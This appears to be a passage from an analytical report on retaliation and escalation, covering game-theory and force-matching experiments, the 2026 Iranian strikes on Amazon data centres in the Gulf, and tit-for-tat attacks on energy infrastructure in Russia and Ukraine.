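A more forgiving version does better. In 1992 the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund worked out how often a player can forgive without rewarding defection. With Axelrod's points, one unprovoked defection gains 2 points, because the defector gets 5 instead of 3. If the defector then cooperates and the opponent retaliates, the defector loses 3 points in that round. An opponent who forgives one defection in three retaliates two-thirds of the time, so the expected loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain. Anyone who forgives more often gives the other player a reason to defect deliberately.

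If both players forgive a third of the time, a feud that begins with one mistake ends after two retaliations on average. If they forgive only a tenth of the time, it ends after nine. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested a strategy that forgives a tenth of the time in 1995, along with a "contrite" strategy, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. The forgiving strategy worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, and the contrite strategy worked even better against players who had adapted to them.

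Contrition is useful when a state knows its missile hit the wrong building, but much less so when the victim has misread an event, because the accused state then has nothing to be contrite about. During a crisis, American officials might mistake a mechanical fault like the one in northern Virginia in July 2026 for sabotage. They would avoid the first wrongful reprisal only if they were willing to let a suspected attack pass or to wait for the engineers' report.

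Forgiveness is harder in war than in the game. A player who forgives gives up a few points out of hundreds, while a president who forgives may have to explain to the families of a dozen dead workers why the country won't retaliate. The game also goes on for many rounds, and both players can always make the next move, whereas B in the earlier example could be down to its last site after three moves. A state also has to judge for itself what response would be equal, because it can't copy an attack exactly as a player copies a defection.

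### An experiment with fingertips

Axelrod thought that returning only nine-tenths of the harm received might help a feud die down. That would work only if each side could judge the harm accurately. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues tested whether people can accurately judge a very simple kind of harm. Two participants each placed a finger under a small lever and took turns to press on the other's finger. The researchers told each of them to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instruction. The force rose by an average of 38% at each turn.

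If each reply exceeds the last by 38%, the second is about 1.9 times the original force and the sixth is about 6.9 times (1.38^6). Under Axelrod's nine-tenths rule, each reply would still exceed the last by 24%, and the sixth would be about 3.7 times the original force. To keep the force steady, each person would have to aim for about 72% of the force they thought they had felt.

Other experiments explain the overshoot. When people press on themselves directly, the brain can predict the sensation its own movement will cause, and it reduces that sensation. The push feels weaker than it is, so people press harder to compensate. *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences* tested 325 adults. A motor pressed a lever onto the left index finger for 2.5 seconds with a force of 1 to 2.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 to 250 grams, and the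 participant then tried to reproduce the force with the right. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* compared pressing directly with moving a slider that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues had already found that people matched the force much more accurately when they controlled it indirectly.

This mechanism can't apply to states, because they have no nervous system to reduce the sensation of the force they use. A general who orders a strike is also more like the person moving the slider than the person pressing with a finger. Even with fingertips, force doesn't escalate indefinitely. In a later experiment, *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, pairs tested over a wider range of forces settled at a stable level. Pairs separated by a curtain reproduced each other's force about as the researchers expected from tests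 of each person alone, while most of those who faced each other pressed back too weakly.

A more general version of the result might apply to states. Two sides that try to match each other's blows can still escalate if each perceives its own as lighter than the ones it receives. Governments could make this error for a different reason than the people in the experiment, because the victim sees the damage and deaths, while the attacker knows what it meant to hit and what it chose to spare. That is plausible, but Shergill and colleagues did not test it, and their 38% figure can't be used to predict how much a country's reply will exceed the attack it answers. States also have days to deliberate and satellite images to help them assess damage, which could make their errors smaller, though pressure from an angry public could make them larger.

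### Late replies and unknown attackers

The examples so far assume that the victim knows who attacked and replies soon afterwards. Covert sabotage or a cyberattack may leave the victim unsure who was responsible for months. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, but the United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many people in the West suspected Russia, but German prosecutors later pursued Ukrainian suspects.

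If intelligence agencies are 80% sure that China paid for a fire at an American AI campus, an immediate reply in kind would have a one-in-five chance of being an unprovoked attack on a nuclear power. Waiting might make the agencies more certain, but it would also make the connection between the fire and the reply less obvious. By the time American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, other governments might remember the fire as an accident. They would see the United States openly strike China and China deny paying for the fire, and Washington might be unable to publish its best evidence without exposing its sources.

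China's leaders might be just as confused. If a junior agency or a hired gang had set the fire without their knowledge, they would see the American strike as the first move. Even if they had ordered the fire, they might have considered the matter closed after months of quiet and see the reply as the start of a new conflict. Such confusion limits Delaney's suggestion that a gradual series of attacks can show a rival where the red lines are, because the United States could not learn China's red lines from sabotage it blamed on somebody else.

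A delay also changes which targets count as equal. The estimated compute at Horinger rose from 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, when another building came into operation. If planners had picked the site in May because it matched an American loss, a strike in late August would have destroyed about twice as much compute as they intended.

A third country might even want the victim to blame the wrong state. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two great powers provoked by a third party. Russia, for example, could gain if the United States and China destroyed each other's data centres. If Russia attacked American data centres and the United States retaliated against China by mistake, the American strike would both look like a first strike and be one, and China would have a real American attack to answer.

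## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought the first series of missile and drone attacks on commercial data centres. Iran carried out nearly all of them, against American companies' sites in the Gulf. It called most of them retaliation, but hardly any followed attacks on similar targets. Iran attacked Amazon's servers in response to the killing of its leaders and commanders, and later in response to a reported American strike on a nuclear power plant. A missile also hit a bank's computing centre in Tehran, and it is still unclear whether the United States or Israel fired it.

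### The first drones

On the first day of the war, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with a barrage against the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones hit two UAE data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

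Amazon confirmed that drones had struck two of its UAE sites directly and that another had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Just Security could not tell whether the drone in Bahrain had narrowly missed the data centre or was meant for something else. Some reports date two of the three attacks to 2 March, but that is when Amazon published its account of the damage.

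The drones damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Banking, payment, taxi and delivery apps in the UAE failed for a time. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software faults that interrupted services around the world. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions.

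In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute, think Iran very probably meant to hit the two UAE sites, because it had been hitting other Gulf targets quite precisely and a data centre is a large target. They suggest three possible motives: to frighten investors away from the Gulf, to learn about the enemy's military systems, and to make ordinary people feel the war. The Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to find out what part the sites played in supporting enemy forces. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either enemy used them for military work.

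NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, an updated version of the Georgia Tech article, gives a simpler explanation, that Iran hit the data centres because they were easy targets. They are big and fragile and had no air defences of their own. Iran also fired at many other targets, including airports and hotels, and by 10 May the UAE had shot down 2,265 drones and 551 ballistic missiles. The two explanations are compatible, since a commander can deliberately choose an easy target.

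### Who struck Bank Sepah

Early on 11 March, a missile destroyed a building on Haghani Street in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, first reported the strike in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The bank was processing military salaries at the time, and The Jerusalem Post expected it to be unable to pay soldiers and Revolutionary Guards for a while. Iranian state television reported that several employees died.

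Accounts differ even about what the building was, though it was certainly nothing like an AI campus. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a branch full of staff. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* described it as the centre that protected the bank's computer systems.

It is unclear who fired the missile. The Jerusalem Post named no attacker. Iran's military command blamed the United States and Israel, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), but Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* blamed Israel alone. Israel seems slightly more likely, because hackers widely linked to it claimed a cyberattack on Bank Sepah in June 2025, during its previous war with Iran. An engineer at a firm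 that supplies Iranian banks with software wrote that the bank's main data was gone and that his team had found the "same story" at the backup site, according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). The cyberattack is only circumstantial evidence, since American forces were also bombing Iran in the weeks around the missile strike and had just as much reason to stop its soldiers' pay.

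In an August article, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), CNN reported that Iran had bombarded several of its neighbours' data centres and that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's". If so, the American attack would be the only clear reply in kind of the war. CNN did not name the site, but Bank Sepah is the best candidate. CNN counted at least five data centres attacked in the region, which would fit two in the UAE, two in Bahrain and Bank Sepah.

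CNN may have meant a different data centre, though. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites a nonprofit, Holistic Resilience, which found that American and Israeli strikes had hit at least two in Tehran. In either case, "responded" implies a motive that nobody has shown. The United States and Israel had already been attacking Iran for eleven days, and they had reason to hit a bank that paid Iranian soldiers whether or not Iran had attacked Amazon.

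Iran threatened within hours to reply in kind. A military spokesman said the enemy was "forcing our hand" to target banks and economic centres linked to the United States and Israel, and warned people to stay a kilometre away from banks. Citigroup and Standard Chartered began to evacuate their Dubai offices, and HSBC closed its branches in Qatar, according to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026).

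On the same day, Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, published a list of 29 technology targets in Israel and the Gulf, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Companies could see from the list which of their other sites might be attacked next, but it did not explain Iran's first attack on Amazon, which came ten days before any such list was published.

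### Data centres for assassinations

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard issued a second list, of eighteen companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Oracle, Tesla and the bank JPMorgan. Ynetnews noted in *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants* that the list left out Amazon. The Guard argued that American technology and AI companies did most of the finding and tracking of the Iranians whom the United States and Israel were assassinating. It said that from 8 pm on 1 April it would respond to any assassination inside Iran by attacking the companies' facilities.

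Amazon's site in Bahrain was nevertheless the next to be hit. The Financial Times reported that an Iranian drone had damaged it on 1 April. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* says that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company, and that Amazon declined to comment. On 2 April the Guard announced that it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon computing centre in Bahrain because of the previous day's assassinations. It called the attack a "first practical warning", according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*. These reports probably describe the same attack.

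The Guard then described each attack as a reprisal for an attack on a particular person. It said the strike on Amazon was for the killing of Mohammad Ali Fathali Zadeh, who commanded a special unit of the Basij, the Guard's militia. The Guard also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai in response to an attempt to kill Kamal Kharrazi, an 81-year-old former foreign minister. Kharrazi was wounded and his wife died. Iranian state media said he had been helping to arrange a meeting with the American vice-president to end the war. Ynetnews and NDTV report the Oracle strike only as an Iranian claim.

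Announcing a rule's trigger and targets in advance could in principle help limit a war, because the other side can see what to avoid. Iran's rule was hard to rely on, because its first confirmed target under the rule was a company that was not on the list, and the trigger was a kind of attack that the United States and Israel had used since the first hour of the war and evidently did not intend to give up.

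CNN's date of 30 April for the first attack on Amazon in Bahrain is almost certainly wrong. The notice AWS posted on its status page that day, quoted in w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, is an update on earlier damage in the UAE. The damage in Bahrain began on 1 March, when a drone came down nearby. The first serious damage there probably dates from about 1 April, since Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that Amazon classed its Middle Eastern sites as "hard down" between late March and early April.

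### The ceasefire and Darkhovin

A first ceasefire took effect on 8 April, and Washington and Tehran agreed another on 17 June. The second soon broke down over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian drone hit a cargo ship on 25 June, and American aircraft bombed missile stores and coastal radars the next day, according to *U.S. Strikes Iran in Response to Attack on Commercial Vessel* (2026) by CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. The United States struck again after an attack on a tanker on 27 June. After Iran reportedly attacked three more ships on 7 July, President Trump declared the agreement over, and from 11 July the United States bombed Iran every night.

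On 17 July, an Iranian attack on an air base in Jordan killed two American service members. The United States struck the units responsible the next day, according to *Iran War Update 7.20.26* (2026) by JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close ties between the United States and Israel. JINSA counted at least 31 Iranian missile and drone attacks on four countries and on shipping between 17 and 20 July.

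Iran also attacked Amazon's data centres again. According to ICTbusiness, the conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on a site at Askar in Bahrain on 18 and 21 July, and on another at Zallaq on 24 July. The Askar site hosts AWS equipment, but Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs it.

The Guard claimed responsibility for the 21 July attack within hours. It said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for American strikes on 20 July against the nuclear power plant that Iran is building at Darkhovin, in the south-west. Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported the claim.

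The dates do not quite fit. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 19, 2026* (2026) reports that Iran's atomic energy agency announced on 19 July that Darkhovin had been struck. American raids in this period typically began in the evening in Washington, early the next morning in Iran, so the plant was probably hit during the night of 18 to 19 July. There may have been a second strike on the Monday, or the Guard may have given the wrong day. But if ACLED is right that Iran first hit Askar on 18 July, that attack probably came before the strike on Darkhovin, in which case it cannot have been retaliation for it.

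The United States has not clearly confirmed that it struck Darkhovin. CENTCOM's summaries for 18 and 20 July list air defences, launch sites, command centres and naval targets, but no nuclear plant. Iran gave a second reason for the attack of 21 July in a Telegram post that CNN quoted. Iran said that Amazon provides computing for American military intelligence, a reason that would have applied at any point in the war.

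The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 22, 2026* (2026) argues that Iran was trying to make its attacks look retaliatory and defensive while it pursued aims of its own. The record at Askar supports this. Governments have an interest in calling an attack a reply because that puts the blame on the other side. An outsider who accepts every such label will see more retaliation than there was.

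### What the satellite images confirm

At first no one could check the July claims, and Amazon again declined to comment. Within a week, Bloomberg News had found damage at both Askar and Zallaq in images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* quotes Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg analyst, who said that the timing and position of the damage matched sharper images released by Tasnim. He added that the European images did not show how severe the damage was. Each Sentinel-2 pixel is at least ten metres across on the ground, so the images can show a burnt roof but not the condition of the servers under it.

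The images therefore confirm that Iran hit the two sites, but not that it destroyed them. The distinction matters because the Guard had already announced in April that it had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, and on 30 July it claimed to have destroyed three F-35 fighters and killed several American officers in Jordan. CENTCOM denied the July claim, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 30, 2026* (2026) calls it false.

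Independent images were also becoming harder to get. The American government had pressed commercial satellite firms and Europe to restrict pictures of the region, according to Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026). The government may have had good military reasons, but the restriction made it harder to judge how much damage a reprisal would have to match.

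### Lost data and insurance

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centres, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the rest. A customer who keeps copies in two zones is safe if one fails.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that UAE customers with a copy in another zone were protected, as the design intended, but that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones. Customers there who had followed the usual advice and spread their data across the region still lost it unless they also had a copy abroad. The design assumes that zones fail independently, which does not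 hold when an enemy chooses to hit several at once.

In a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions since March, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment, but it gave no date for reopening and did not say which attacks had destroyed the data. The July missiles interrupted very little because the region they hit had been out of service for months, but they may have ruined disks that engineers still hoped to read.

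The strikes did not visibly hurt Amazon's business. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, and Amazon kept to its plan to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year. The Gulf states may have lost more. They had pledged over $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States and hoped to become the world's third centre for AI. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for AI data centres after the attacks (cited in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

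Insurance is part of the reason. CNN reported that premiums for data centres were rising steeply where insurers would offer cover at all. An American insurance broker said that some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead with projects. Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. The comparison exaggerates a little, since one drone would not destroy a campus and most drones did not get through. But insurers have to price the possibility of many drones, and they have few past attacks to base a price on.

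Investors could have the same effect on construction, on a larger scale, after an attack on the United States. The effect appeared in the Gulf within months, even though the attackers had hit only a few older sites.

### Which replies were in kind

Almost none of the reprisals in this exchange hit the same type of target as the attack they answered.

| Date (2026) | Target | What it answered, according to the attacker | Confirmation | In kind? |
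|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | The wider barrage answered the killing of Khamenei | Amazon | No |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | No reason known | Iranian state media; attacker uncertain | Only if the attacker meant it to answer the strikes on Amazon |
| About 1 April | Amazon in Bahrain | Killing of a Basij commander | Bahrain confirmed a fire | No |
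| About 2 April | Oracle in Dubai | Attempt to kill Kharrazi | Iranian claim only | No |
| 18 July | Amazon at Askar, Bahrain | No separate reason known | ACLED | Unclear |
| 21 July | Amazon at Askar again | Darkhovin, and Amazon's military work | ACLED; satellites show damage | No |
| 24 July | Amazon at Zallaq, Bahrain | Amazon's military work | ACLED; satellites show damage | No |

The other test, equal harm, is harder to apply. There is no agreed way to weigh servers against a militia commander. The power plant at Darkhovin and a data centre are both expensive industrial sites, so their losses might be easier to compare, but neither side published what it had lost. The losses also fell on different parties. The plant belonged to the Iranian state, while the missiles at Askar hit a building that was run by a Bahraini company and housed an American company's equipment.

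The United States responded differently, by trying to destroy whatever had made each attack possible, an aim an enemy can understand. After the attacks on ships, it bombed missile stores and radars, and after the deaths in Jordan it bombed the units that had fired. Trump then made that aim less clear by threatening a disproportionate response. In a post on 20 July, quoted in JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.21.26* (2026), he promised retaliation "many times over" for every American soldier killed.

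The Americans killed Iran's head of state on the first day, and Iran could hardly have replied in kind. It had no way to kill an American president or bomb a nuclear plant in the United States. A weaker state has to retaliate against whatever it can reach, and data centres were in range, poorly protected and owned by famous American companies. Iran attacked them more as a substitute for targets it could not hit than because it had singled them out for a contest over AI.

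### Effects on the fighting

The attacks on Amazon had no visible effect on American operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that American forces use AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude and did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected them. American bombing continued after the March strikes, and it continued after the cruise missiles hit Askar on 21 July. Two days later, American forces bombed Iranian command centres, drone stores and communication networks, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026).

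That is weak evidence about data centres in general, because American rules keep most military data at home and AWS had moved its customers out of Bahrain long before July. An attack on a site that American forces depended on might have had very different results. Other experts told Axios that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace a data centre lost in wartime.

Bank Sepah had the clearest link to a military function, and the attack there affected Iran. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that the purpose may have been to encourage desertion by stopping soldiers' pay, but Iranian forces went on fighting. In July, the Washington Post reported an American intelligence assessment that further strikes of the kind then under way were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. By then, further Iranian attacks on Amazon also seemed unlikely to soften its opponents' position.

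### Why the missiles stayed in the region

Iran did not strike data centres in the United States mainly because it has no missile or drone that can cross an ocean. It also had little need for one, since the data centres it wanted to hit, built by American companies, were a few hundred kilometres from its coast.

Cyberattacks, which do not depend on range, reached further. In March, a hacking group with documented ties to Tehran crippled the worldwide operations of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. The group called this retaliation for a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that had killed more than 170 people, most of them schoolgirls. Any tacit limit on geography therefore covered only physical attacks. Range obviously constrained those attacks, so there is no way to know whether Iran was also observing a limit.

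In its June and July announcements, CENTCOM cited attacks on ships and the deaths of American service members as reasons for its strikes, but not the damage to Amazon's servers. The American government seems to have treated that damage as a company's loss in a foreign country. It might react differently to an attack on a data-centre campus in Ohio, particularly if workers died.

Both sides also had chances to stop. Iran International reported that Qatar and Pakistan urged them on 20 July to stop fighting and return to the June agreement. By 26 July the United States had paused its strikes, and JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) cites American newspaper reports that Trump had put aside plans for a significant escalation. Meanwhile, the war had spread to the Houthis in Yemen, militias in Iraq and several Gulf states.

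None of this offers much reassurance about a war with China, because China would have longer-range weapons, a much larger cyber force and nuclear weapons to deter an American reply. However, the Gulf record suggests that a government can lose data centres abroad without feeling obliged to retaliate.

### Rezaei's threat

In the autumn, Iran still saw threats against data centres as useful leverage. On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would respond to any new American attack by hitting data centres that American companies were building in the Middle East. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," and describes the sites Iran had hit until then as non-AI data centres.

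The threat had the form Schelling described, since it depended on something Iran had so far left alone. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* reports that the threat applied only if Washington resumed military action, so the United States could avoid the attack by doing nothing. An unfinished AI campus would match Darkhovin, an unfinished power plant, more closely than Amazon's working servers had.

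Rezaei's prediction about the economic effects is less convincing. He said that an attack could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's wealth would be safe. Amazon's losses in Bahrain and the UAE caused no such crisis. The AI campuses would be worth far more, and the share prices of many companies depend on them, so markets could plausibly fall. But most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, well out of Iran's range.

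### Data centres in Russia and Ukraine

Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with cruise missiles early in its invasion. Iran was therefore not the first state to fire a missile at a data centre, and CNN's statement that physical attacks on data centres are "unique to 2026" is wrong. The evidence better fits RUSI's narrower claim that nobody had previously used physical force against the public cloud.

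Both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine have attacked data centres. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, includes the two countries, along with the Gulf, among the places where such attacks are opening a new front. Ukraine's best-known success was a 2024 cyberattack on a data centre that served Russian military customers.

About a week before the invasion, Ukraine prepared for missile strikes by changing a law that had kept government data out of the public cloud. It then copied its most important records to data centres elsewhere in Europe, and its government kept working after the missile attack. The armed forces' Delta system, which shows commanders where friendly and enemy units are, also runs on the public cloud, according to RUSI.

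With the data abroad, Russia would have to attack data centres in other countries to destroy it. Many of those countries belong to NATO, and a missile fired at one of them could start a war with the whole alliance, including its three nuclear powers. Iran faced no such obstacle in the Gulf, where it was already firing at the countries that hosted Amazon's servers.

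## Strikes on power and fuel in Ukraine, Russia and the Gulf

Missile attacks on data centres are still rare, but Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power grid since October 2022, and Ukraine has attacked Russian refineries steadily since early 2024. Each government says it is retaliating for the other's attacks. They have tried several times to stop, but no announced energy ceasefire has lasted longer than about a month. In the Gulf war of 2026, the reprisal more closely matched the attack that prompted it. After an attack on its largest gas field, Iran hit a Qatari plant fed by the same underground reservoir.

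### From fuel depots to power stations

In the first months of the invasion, Russia mostly attacked energy sites that helped supply the Ukrainian army. It wrecked the refinery at Kremenchuk, burned fuel depots and hit substations that powered the electric railways carrying Western weapons east. In September 2022, just after Ukrainian troops retook most of the Kharkiv region, Russian missiles hit a power station in the city of Kharkiv. On 10 October, Russia began attacking the grid across the country.

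President Putin presented the October attack as retaliation for an explosion two days earlier on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Speaking about the power cuts that December, he asked who had hit the bridge first. But Kharkiv had lost power a month before the explosion, and Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian units had received orders for the wider campaign about a week before it. If that is right, Russia had already decided to attack, and the explosion may explain only the date.

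By mid-November, nearly half of Ukraine's energy system was out of action, according to the country's prime minister. Repair crews kept most of the country supplied for part of each day, and by April 2023 Ukraine could export electricity again.

The next winter was quieter. Ukrainian officials later told the Financial Times that the two sides had reached a tacit understanding in autumn 2023 to leave each other's energy sites alone. If so, this was an example of the unspoken limits Schelling described, though Russia may also have been saving missiles. The lull ended in early 2024, when Ukraine attacked Russian refineries with drones and Russia resumed bombing power stations, which Putin called a forced response. By June, Ukraine had lost generating capacity equal to about half of the previous winter's peak demand. The Washington Post reported that Qatar was preparing to host talks that August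 on a mutual halt to strikes on energy sites, but Ukrainian troops then invaded Russia's Kursk region and the talks did not take place.

Ukraine was hitting refineries and Russia was hitting power stations, so neither side was replying in kind. Ukraine chose refineries because they supply the Russian army with fuel and the Russian state with money, and many were within range of cheap drones. Russia had few Ukrainian refineries left to attack, but Ukraine's power system depended on a limited number of large plants and substations.

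The two sides' targets became more alike in autumn 2025, when Ukraine began to hit power stations in Russian border regions and near Moscow. President Zelensky had warned that if Russia threatened Kyiv with a blackout, the Kremlin should expect one in Moscow. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* that Russia's energy minister is stockpiling equipment and mobile generators, although he still calls the grid stable. Stanovych also reports that the ministry admits in a draft decree that sabotage directly affects electricity and heat output.

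Both campaigns moved from fuel towards civilian power, and there was a military argument for every step. Diesel runs tanks as well as tractors, and a substation that supplies an arms factory usually also supplies the flats around it. A government that accepts this argument for one dual-use facility can apply it to nearly every part of a grid.

### Capacity lost and restored

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy sector intensified again in the autumn of 2026. The Ukrainian energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes between September and late November, or at least a dozen a day, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Kyiv and three other regions were each hit more than a hundred times.

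Russia's targets had also changed. Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov mapped the strikes from August to October for the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua, in *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України* (2026). They found that Russia was attacking substations and power lines more often and over a wider area, and was trying to cut Kyiv off from the rest of the grid. Maxim Timchenko, the head of DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, explained in EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026) that customers can lose power even while power stations are generating, because the electricity cannot reach them.

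There is no single reliable figure for how much capacity Ukraine has left, and the available ones measure different things.

| Date (2026) | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June | 9 GW lost, of which Ukraine planned to restore 6.2 GW before winter | Ukrainian energy ministry |
| June | 15–16 GW available this winter at best, against 18–19 GW needed | TASS, from Ukrainian ministry data |
| September | Regional plans for protecting heat, water and power 47% complete, with 300 MW still missing | Euromaidan Press |
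| November | Capacity of the power system down by a factor of nearly 3.5 | Forbes |

The first row is a plan from Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. Ukraine probably fell short of it, since Timchenko said in November that many damaged plants would stay offline until at least the following summer. The second estimate is a TASS calculation published in Life.ru's *Украину предупредили о сложной зиме из-за дефицита мощностей энергогенерации* (2026). TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in making Ukraine look weak, but its calculation implies a shortage of between a tenth and a fifth, which would fit the scheduled cuts that most regions now have. The progress figure is from Helme's *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (2026).

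Lenta.ru's *Мощность энергосистемы Украины сократилась* (2026) relayed the Forbes figure to Russian readers. If the figure is right, Ukraine has about 29% of its former capacity left. If the comparison is with capacity before the invasion, part of the loss comes from capture rather than bombing, because Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022.

Russia's losses are harder to establish. Zelensky says Ukrainian strikes have disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity. Refineries often restart some units within weeks, so the share out of action on any given day may be lower than the share hit. Russia also agreed in October to sell diesel to the United States, which suggests it had some to spare or expected to.

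### How repair changes the value of a strike

A grid's recovery depends on how quickly crews can repair it between attacks. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that new strikes were damaging equipment before crews had finished repairing it, and that one strike left a crater the size of a house.

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker disables a share s of the working substations every week, and crews restore a share r of the broken ones. The grid settles at the point where losses and repairs balance, which leaves this share working:

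r / (r + s)

If an attacker disables 5% of working substations each week and crews repair 20% of the disabled ones, the share working settles at four-fifths. Doubling the rate of attack lowers that share to two-thirds. If the attacks stay the same but repairs slow to 5% a week because spare transformers run out, it falls to half. In this example, using up the defender's spares keeps more substations out of service than doubling the attacks. The largest transformers take years to replace, so Russia has good reason to concentrate on substations.

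The same arithmetic helps explain the quarrels over ceasefires. In a thirty-day pause, crews who repair 20% of the remaining damage each week would fix about 62% of the total, while crews who repair 5% a week would fix about 20%. A pause in early autumn therefore helps the side with the damaged grid prepare for winter. In September, sources familiar with the Kremlin's position told the Financial Times that Putin did not want an energy deal before winter because he thought attacks in the cold could force Kyiv into concessions, according to Meduza's *Trump again says Russia and Ukraine agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026).

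### The energy ceasefires

The first announced ceasefire began in March 2025, when Putin agreed in a call with President Trump to halt attacks on energy infrastructure for thirty days. The Kremlin said he had ordered his forces to comply. Reuters called the halt a potential "genuine de-escalation", though it fell short of the wider agreement Washington wanted. A week later the United States reached separate deals with Russia and Ukraine covering energy targets and the Black Sea. Reuters' *Kremlin praises its talks with US after deals are announced* reports that Washington also agreed to push for lifting some sanctions on Moscow.

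With two separate deals and no joint text, the parties disagreed on when the thirty days had started. Russia counted from the telephone call and Ukraine from the deals a week later. When a gas metering station in the Kursk region caught fire between those dates, each side accused the other of shelling it. In mid-April Ukraine's foreign minister counted more than thirty Russian violations. A Russian state television report, Vesti.ru's *Песков заявил, что моратория от Киева на удары по НПЗ фактически не было* (2026), puts Ukrainian violations at about 130 and says that Russia kept strictly to the terms. No neutral monitor checked either count, and Russia let the halt lapse in April.

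The pause of early 2026 was shorter and more successful. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, dates it from 25 January to 1 February, during extreme cold, and reports that Trump praised Putin for keeping his word. Its short length and fixed end made it easier to keep. Russia resumed large attacks within days.

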